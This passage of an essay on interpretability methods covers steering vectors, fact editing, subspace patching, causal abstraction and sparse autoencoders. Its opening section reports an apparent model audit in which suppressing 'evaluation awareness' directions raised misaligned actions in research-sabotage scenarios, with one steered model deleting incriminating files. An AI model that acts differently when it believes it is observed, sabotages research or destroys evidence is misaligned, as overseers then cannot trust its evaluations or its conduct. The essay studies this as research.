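The control was uneven, though. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, or one or a few cases. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero whichever vector the auditors used. The vectors were even less useful for prediction. In 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, the activity of four of the features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, even among those that did not mention testing.

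What the audit shows about the model's own concepts is less clear. The audit fits Hacking's pattern well in one respect, because the auditors used the vectors as tools for studying something else. But they had few well-established facts about the vectors to rely on. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that a vector might mix evaluation awareness with good conduct, so that subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not seem to be about ethics.

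Steering may also have made the model reason less well. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. The successful label, "evaluation awareness", also covers vectors with labels ranging from "Fantasy / fiction" to "Living in a simulation or dream", and these vectors affect behaviour differently. I would not infer a single variable from them, and the system card describes evaluation awareness as probably complex and multidimensional.

 

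*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes similar experiments on models trained to act differently during evaluations. These models test the method better because the researchers know in advance what should change when steering removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

### Steering against prompting

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, measured how well steering works on an easy task. They chose ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" Steering counted as successful if the model's short continuation mentioned the topic. A language model also rated the text's coherence, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

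Pushing harder raised the success rate at first but made the text worse. In one example, a moderate push towards yoga produced a plausible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica, and a stronger one produced the word "Yoga" over and over. The logit lens and a close variant of it generally gave the best results on these topics, succeeding about 50 to 60 per cent of the time while keeping coherence close to normal. The logit lens takes its directions from the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for each token, so every token has its own direction.

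Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of the steering methods. Prompting also generally did better on harder targets, such as making the model answer in French. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, prompting controlled models better than editing their activations. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* later tried to make a model obsessed with the Eiffel Tower by steering a sparse autoencoder feature, but this worked less well than an instruction in the system prompt.

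A prompt gives excellent control over a model's behaviour but identifies nothing inside the network, so how well someone can control a model is not a measure of how well they have identified a concept.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that their probes detected all ten topics with 100 per cent accuracy, yet steering with those probes took much larger edits than steering with the logit lens. For a given topic, the directions from sparse autoencoders were almost perpendicular to those from the logit lens, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder features mostly reflect words already in the text, while the logit lens reflects the next word. If so, "the yoga direction" could refer to at least two variables, one for whether yoga has come up in the text and one for whether the model is about to write the word.

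### Editing facts where they are not stored

Control might reveal where the network stores a variable, even if it does not reveal what the variable means. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for facts stored in a network.

The researchers used a method called causal tracing to locate a fact. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry information about the fact.

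Hase and colleagues changed facts using ROME, which edits the weights of one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If the edit works by overwriting the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. They checked this for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

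Part of the explanation is that ROME works at almost every layer. At every layer tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. An edit that works at almost every layer can't show where a fact is stored. Successful editing therefore doesn't confirm tracing, though the result doesn't show that tracing is wrong.

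Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They repeated an earlier experiment on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated true from false answers, then added steering vectors at those heads, which made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure at 16 random heads had much less effect, which seems to show that the chosen heads are special.

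Wang and Veitch then replaced the steering vectors with edits trained to be as effective as possible. At the chosen heads, these edits worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but they often worked just as well at random heads. Of 24 random heads, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Wang and Veitch suggest that the random heads had looked worse at first because their steering vectors were poor. The procedure computed the vectors from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a bad probe probably also had a noisy vector.

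This limits what any comparison with random directions can show, including the one in the Claude audit. Such a comparison can rule out that every push of that size has the same effect, but not that a better-chosen push in an unrelated direction would work just as well.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how an edit can succeed without changing the variable the network normally uses. They studied subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy the value along one direction from one run into the other.

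A toy network shows how this can go wrong. It takes a number x and computes three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output equals x. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but dormant, because it is 0 for every input.

For an input of 1 the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch the first run with the second run's value along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that involves only the first two numbers. The value along v rises from 1/√2 to 5/√2, which adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0). The internal numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the patch never changed the third number, which normally carries the input to the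 output. The disconnected first number differs between the two inputs, so patching along v also changes the dormant second number, which affects the output.

The size of the edit would not have revealed this, because the patch (2, 2, 0) is only half as long as the natural difference between the two runs, (4, 0, 4). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the general point that a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference.

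Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using the sentences described earlier, in which the model must name whoever received the drink. They trained a direction in an MLP layer (a block of neurons inside a transformer layer) so that patching along it would change the answer. This patching reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased it by 8 per cent.

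The same mechanism may explain the results on fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight edit ROME makes. An edit could therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing the part that the next weights ignore and patching along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that the output weights read is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of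 5, so the right direction fails. The suspicious direction gives 2.6, so the wrong direction does better on the test than the right one.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching in the MLP layers changed the model's answer to the predicted name at most 4.2 per cent of the time, although GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own work relies on interchange interventions, which the next section explains, and they expect a much higher success rate.

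The reply succeeds against the test, but the underlying problem remains. In the toy network, someone who named v "the input variable" would be describing a route the network never uses on its own. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state, so comparing a direction with its whole layer is not a decisive check either. Makelov and colleagues accept that direction because it agrees with an earlier, independent analysis of the circuit and because further experiments confirmed its role. They also argue that directions in the residual stream, where most steering is done, are less prone to the problem.

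### What a feature connects to

If successful steering can be misleading, it helps to know which parts of the network normally use a feature. In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied pairs of features that look alike but have different effects when used for steering.

Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active features both seemed to mean "green", judging by the texts that activated them most and the words they promoted. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. This was because the first fed into later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the second fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web designers use for colours.

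This suggested a new experiment. If the second feature is about green as a hex code, suppressing it should change the model's answer when someone asks for the code. Suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. What the researchers had learned about the feature is close to what Hacking calls a home truth, because they used it to predict an effect they had not yet seen.

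The method is still far from reliable. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar features, with only one feature in each group that steered the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking would average 0.5, its score improved from 0.446 with the usual descriptions to 0.355 when it was also given the later features. The better score is still closer to chance than to perfect, and ten groups is a small sample.

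### From a handle on refusal to a refusal variable

Calling a direction the model's refusal variable, and not just a way to control refusal, requires evidence that it is specific to refusal. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or a film. Steering with them can make the model refuse questions about people it recognises, or invent facts about people it doesn't. Someone who saw only the refusals might call such a direction "refusal", when "unfamiliar name" would be a better label. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm tests specificity well, because it distinguished two directions that both produced refusals.

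The direction should also transfer to requests that were not used to find it. The 11 refusal directions give mixed evidence, since adding one affects every kind of refusal but removing the safety direction does not stop every kind. If the model uses the variable, its value without steering should also predict which requests the model will decline. The vectors in the Claude audit did poorly on the corresponding test.

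Finally, the variable should combine with others in ways that researchers can predict. Suppose harmfulness leads to refusal only through the refusal direction. A researcher could push a harmless request along the harmfulness direction while holding its value along the refusal direction at the normal level. The model should then describe the request as harmful but still comply with it. If it refuses, harmfulness must also affect the reply by another route, and the proposed variable is at most part of the mechanism. Such predictions come from a hypothesis about how several variables interact, so testing them means comparing the network with a whole algorithm.

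## Can matched interventions show that a network runs a given algorithm?

Suppose someone proposes that a network adds a, b and c by computing S = a + b and then S + c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that started with b + c would give the same ones. But the proposal also implies what will happen if someone changes only S. Causal abstraction is a relation between an algorithm and a network in which interventions on one match interventions on the other, under a fixed map between them. Testing for this relation is the most demanding check researchers have on the claim that a network uses a given variable.

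### Swapping one variable

The standard test uses interchange interventions, which give a variable the value it would have for a different input. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm's variable S, the sum of the first two numbers, is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Running the algorithm on the base with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. A researcher makes the matching change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly carry S from the source run into the base run and letting the later layers finish. The network passes if it also outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the copied activations don't affect the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that they carry the sum of all three numbers.

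The network would also output 12 if the copied activations carried b + c, since 1 + 11 = 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two possibilities, because swapping a + b still gives 12 but swapping b + c gives 13. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. Researchers have to choose inputs for which the swap would give different outputs under rival algorithms.

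Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output:

IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ [A(bᵢ; S ← S(sᵢ)) = N(bᵢ; h_S ← h_S(sᵢ))]

Here bᵢ and sᵢ are the base and source inputs of pair i, A and N are the outputs of the algorithm and the network, and h_S is the part of the activation that supposedly carries S. The bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes.

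Unlike most steering, a swap uses only values that the network produces for some input. But the network may never produce the mixture of copied and original values on its own, so a swap can also succeed through a dormant pathway.

### Learning where a variable is

In a hand-built network, it can be obvious what to swap. Geiger and colleagues describe one that implements their toy circuit, which checks whether two pairs of inputs either both match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the first pair match, and exactly one is positive if they don't, so together the two neurons encode the variable B₁. Variables are rarely this easy to locate in trained networks. In a network that had learned the same task, researchers found no sets of neurons that matched the circuit's variables, but they could recover the variables by rotating a layer's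 activations.

Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation. A researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable. The method multiplies the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R, copies the first k numbers from the source to the base, and rotates the result back:

h′ = R⁻¹(first k numbers of Rh_source, other numbers of Rh_base)

The network then continues from h′. Gradient descent adjusts R so that the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

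Researchers test the rotation on new pairs of inputs because training maximises the same score they later report. Even then, some of the success may come from the rotation rather than the network, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible map within each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, on every interchange intervention, under four further assumptions:

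- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

The addition example shows why this works. Suppose a network computes b + c first and never computes a + b. Since every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can recover the input (1, 2, 3) from its activation, calculate a + b = 3, and put the result in one coordinate, while the other coordinates keep a record of the input. Swapping in a 9 from the source then creates a combination that no real input produces, a 9 together with the record of (1, 2, 3). The map's designer is therefore free to turn this combination back into an activation that makes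 the network output 12, so the swap succeeds only because the map did the addition.

Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training finds such maps in practice. They used the matching task from the toy circuit, with lists of four numbers as inputs, and a network with three layers of 16 neurons. The accuracy of the expected algorithm fell substantially in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with nonlinear maps. The most complex maps also scored above 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50.

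The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the person who received something, as in the sentences about John and Mary. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million swaps in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, although the theorem doesn't cover these models because they can't do the task.

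A map this powerful also can't help researchers choose between algorithms. In another task, a network could compute "(A and B) or (B and C)" as written, or as the equivalent "B and (A or C)". The second version scored higher with rotations, particularly in the later layers, but both versions scored almost perfectly with nonlinear maps.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. One algorithm for the matching task stored a copy of the first input, and its score stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99 per cent of them right. When they trained it on 1.28 million, it never got above 55 per cent, even on the training swaps. They think the map was too small for the function it had to learn.

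### What linear maps assume

A rotation has much less freedom because it has to find S along the same directions for every input, and after a swap it can return only one activation, which may not lead the network to output 12. In the largest Pythia model, rotations approached a perfect score only when training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress on the task. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout, including before training.

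Part of a rotation's score can still come from the rotation itself rather than from the network. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotations had learned part of the task.

The restriction to rotations assumes that the network stores the variable in a linear subspace, which can have more than one dimension. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. But rotations can't isolate every variable. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that had learned to repeat lists of symbols. The direction of an activation vector in these networks identifies the symbol and its size gives the position in the list, so two occurrences of the same symbol lie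 on the same line.

A failed test with rotations is therefore ambiguous. The network may not use the algorithm, or it may use the algorithm but encode the variable nonlinearly. It may also compute the variable in two places, so that swapping one copy has little effect. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar problem in experiments that disable important components, where backup pathways can keep the behaviour unchanged.

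It is unclear whether language models often use nonlinear codes for such variables. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no case in a pretrained large language model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results in a competition to locate variables in language models. Those methods may have found real nonlinear codes, or more flexible maps may just be better at fitting the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they point out that researchers debating probes never settled the same question.

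### Does generalisation separate explanation from fitting?

Geiger and colleagues accept that networks implement algorithms very easily when the maps are unrestricted. They count this as implementation because the map gives perfect control over everything the algorithm describes, but they deny that every implementation is a good explanation.

They illustrate this with a second circuit for the matching task. It computes D₁, which is 1 if the first pair match, and computes the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs. Nothing in the circuit computes whether the second pair match. But a map can define a variable for the second pair as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and with suitable interventions the circuit then behaves exactly like the original one. Many people would say that the second circuit does not really use the original algorithm.

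Geiger and colleagues say people react this way because they usually want an explanation to help them predict what a system will do in new situations. If we think a child who can match shapes and facial expressions has a general way of judging sameness, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. Similarly, new inputs should set an algorithm's variables to the right values if those variables are native to the network, but there is little reason to expect this if they are only a product of the map.

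One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. In their main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but could reuse names from the training sentences. When the test sentences used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, probably because they had depended on the particular names in the training sentences. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored 100 per cent and rotations scored reasonably high.

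The matching task supports the reply less well. Its inputs are random numbers from a continuous range, so the test inputs were almost certainly new, yet the maps still scored above 80 per cent on untrained networks. A map can generalise because it has learned a rule for comparing inputs, even if the network hasn't. Good performance on new inputs therefore rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show whether the network or the map does the computing. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with multi-layered reversible networks, but this is true only for the algorithm that stored a copy of the first input.

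Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy can help show whether the map, rather than the network, is computing the algorithm. If it is, the map should succeed on both. Researchers could also train a map on some kinds of intervention and test it on others. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on swaps of the first comparison, the second, and both together. A stricter test would train a map on single swaps and test it on double ones.

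There is also evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict a model's behaviour. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the variables. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers might be asked the same question about Turkish lira. One of their methods checks whether the model has formed the variable for the new input, and another uses the variable's value. Both predicted correctness on unfamiliar inputs better than methods that ignored the features' causal role. This is the kind of success Geiger and colleagues ask for. It shows that the variables are useful, but doesn't rule out that others would be too.

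### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can check their methods on networks built to run a known algorithm. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, or train a network until interchange interventions on it have the same effects as in a chosen algorithm. *InterpBench* (2024) combines these ideas in 86 small transformers, most of which copy the structure of compiled programs but get their weights from training. Earlier evaluations had mostly relied on circuits found by hand in models such as GPT-2, where nobody knows the true algorithm.

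Testing methods on a network whose true circuit is known can change which one looks best. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for finding the connections a network uses to name the person who received something. On GPT-2, where methods were scored by how well the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour, patching each connection separately did best. But on a network with a known circuit, this method scored 0.28 at ranking true connections above false ones, while random ranking scored 0.44 and the best method 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because they used fewer examples, as the method is slow, and because it tests connections one at a time and so can miss combined effects.

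A method that fails on such networks is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success doesn't guarantee that it will. The networks are small, and their designers chose algorithms that people can write down. Using them to judge causal abstraction is also somewhat circular, because interchange interventions define the right answer during training. A network can pass the interchange intervention test for other algorithms as well as the intended one, as the tiny XOR networks did.

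Most of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses ordinary language models, where the algorithm is only a hypothesis. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the correct choice and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its choices A to D, with the fourth correct, and the source question labels them W to Z, with the second correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer B, the base question's second letter. Swapping in the source's letter should make it answer X.

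The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy at any layer for Llama-3.1 8B. It compares distributed alignment search with swapping the whole activation.

| Task | Variable | Learned subspace (%) | Whole activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple multiple choice | Letter of the answer | 100 | 100 |
| Simple multiple choice | Position of the answer | 91 | 68 |
| Science questions | Letter of the answer | 99 | 100 |
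| Science questions | Position of the answer | 84 | 72 |
| Facts about cities | Continent | 83 | 62 |
| Facts about cities | Country | 64 | 53 |
| Two-digit addition | Carried 1 | 65 | 45 |

The perfect score for the letter shows little, because swapping the whole activation works just as well. For position, swapping only the learned subspace works better than swapping the whole activation, which is good evidence that the model represents position separately from the letter.

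The results for addition are harder to interpret. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a 1 from the ones column, but they carry nothing when adding 30 and 47. If a model also uses a carry, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. Interventions on the learned subspace produced such changes only some of the time in Llama, and no more often than chance in Gemma-2 2B. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. The benchmark results don't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody knows how the models add.

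### What a pass establishes

The evidence is strongest when a rotation works on new kinds of input and fails on untrained copies of the network. That pattern is hard to explain unless some quantity in the trained network plays the role of the proposed variable. It supports the interpretation under both standards, because the interpretation correctly predicts the effects of interventions and the result is evidence about what later layers use. Steering usually provides weaker evidence because it tests only whether a behaviour increases or decreases, while a proposed algorithm predicts a particular output for each swap.

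The test still doesn't identify the network's basic variables. In both audio networks, an algorithm that uses speech and music gets a perfect score under one rotation, and an algorithm that uses their difference and sum gets one under another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

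Causal abstraction therefore brings the two standards closer together, but mostly by making the tests harder to pass. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment, which states the result accurately. To claim that the variable is the network's own, researchers also need a reason to prefer one alignment over another. Interchange interventions alone can't supply that reason, because each one relies on an alignment to determine what to swap.

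## Do methods that find features without labels find the network's own units?

A probe needs labelled examples, a steering vector needs contrasting prompts, and causal abstraction needs a proposed algorithm. Each method requires a person to think of the concept first. That person may choose the wrong concept, as researchers did when they probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs, or may never think of the right one. Researchers therefore wanted a method that would list a network's variables without anyone specifying them in advance.

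Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's own units, but for years most researchers thought they were the wrong ones because so many are hard to label. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

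For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose later layers measure the activation along each direction and set negative results to zero. If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only A is detected. If B and C are both present, the activation is (−1, 0), and each is measured at half its real strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0).

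The scheme works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. This is plausible for language, since few sentences are about both meningitis and the Byzantine Empire. It also works better in larger spaces, which have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions. But each neuron then helps represent several concepts, so researchers have to recover the directions to find the concepts.

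### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give its standard form. For an activation h, it computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

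The list f has one number for each feature in the dictionary, and σ makes these numbers zero or positive, with most of them zero. Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its number in f, plus a constant b_dec. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features. S(f) is often the sum of the numbers in f, and a larger λ makes f sparser but the reconstruction less accurate. Some designs add the third term, for example to revive features that have stopped activating. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening the directions. TopK, a popular variant, has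 no penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers.

Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers. On average, 35 to 44 features were active at a time, regardless of dictionary size. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with the smallest dictionary to 1.14 with the largest.

### Labelling and scoring the features

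Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers use a language model. They give it passages that activate a feature, often alongside passages that don't, and ask what the activating passages have in common. They then test whether the label predicts the feature's activity.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three such tests. In simulation, a model uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In detection, the model identifies which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Detection and fuzzing take much less compute than simulation.

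The scores depend on which passages researchers choose. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a vague label can separate a feature's strongest passages from random text, while a very specific label may miss passages that moderately activate the feature. A high score also shows only that people can predict when the feature is active, and the network might never use it.

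### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then labelled and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each word, with new noise each time a word appeared.

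For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained network and the random copies overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that the scores could distinguish trained networks from random ones.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The average scores did not reflect this difference, partly because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. The labels for such features could still be poor. In one random network, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with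 authority over something.

So Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score is not evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks.

They also suggest why random networks have describable features. Suppose each input vector is h = Dz, where z is a long list, mostly zeros, of what is present in the text, and D gives each item a direction. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W produces Wh = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may recover z just as well after the layer as before it. Experiments on small random networks suggest that nonlinear steps also preserve this sparse structure, and may even add to it.

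### How many features come back with a new random seed?

If a dictionary lists the network's real variables, training it again should give roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

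The features come out in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by either direction gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

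By this measure, the two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42 per cent of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features got lower label scores on average, but many were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its closest partner in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that autoencoder would not have found it.

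The overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent overlap for GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the summed penalty in place of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the penalty gives more stable features. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which counts against the hope that scale will reveal the true list of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

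In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that, across several models and autoencoder designs, the features that recur carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Unstable features matter little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, however, they cover subspaces that do recur, and each autoencoder divides these subspaces differently. The choice of axes in the two audio networks was arbitrary in the same way. In artificial data whose true features were known, autoencoders could find the right subspace without identifying the individual features in it. The subspace may therefore belong to the network even when its division into features is arbitrary.

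### Splitting and combining

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its entries. Leask and colleagues asked whether any size gives canonical units, their term for a unique and complete list of parts that can't be divided further.

A test of completeness added features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, which was now counted twice. Most of the features that helped had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary. Of 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next size down. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed activations noticeably worse where that phrase occurred.

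Larger dictionaries also split a smaller dictionary's features into narrower ones. Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded characters. But Leask and colleagues found that some features get further from the basic units as dictionaries grow, because the larger dictionary merges several features from the smaller one.

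The sparsity penalty explains why. A network might, for example, represent three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one could have nine, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, describing a blue square with both gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the penalty favours the combination. For the same reason, "speech plus music" looked like a basic concept in the collection of film trailers.

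To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The new autoencoder described each direction using about four of 2,304 more general features. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into features including scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of these more general features, a language model picked the correct original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

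These parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so they may leave out much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A feature can also have parts and still be a unit for the network, if some later computation responds to that particular combination. Leask and colleagues studied two models and no very large dictionaries, but their results make it unlikely that any single dictionary size is the right one. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

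### Structure in the data or in the computation

A sparse autoencoder's training objective depends on the network's activations but not on how the network uses them. Two networks with the same activations at one layer would get the same dictionary, even if their later layers did different things. If texts about chemistry cluster in the activations because they share words, an autoencoder can find a "chemistry" feature even if no later layer uses it. The dictionary would then describe the structure of the data, as it presumably did for the networks with random weights.

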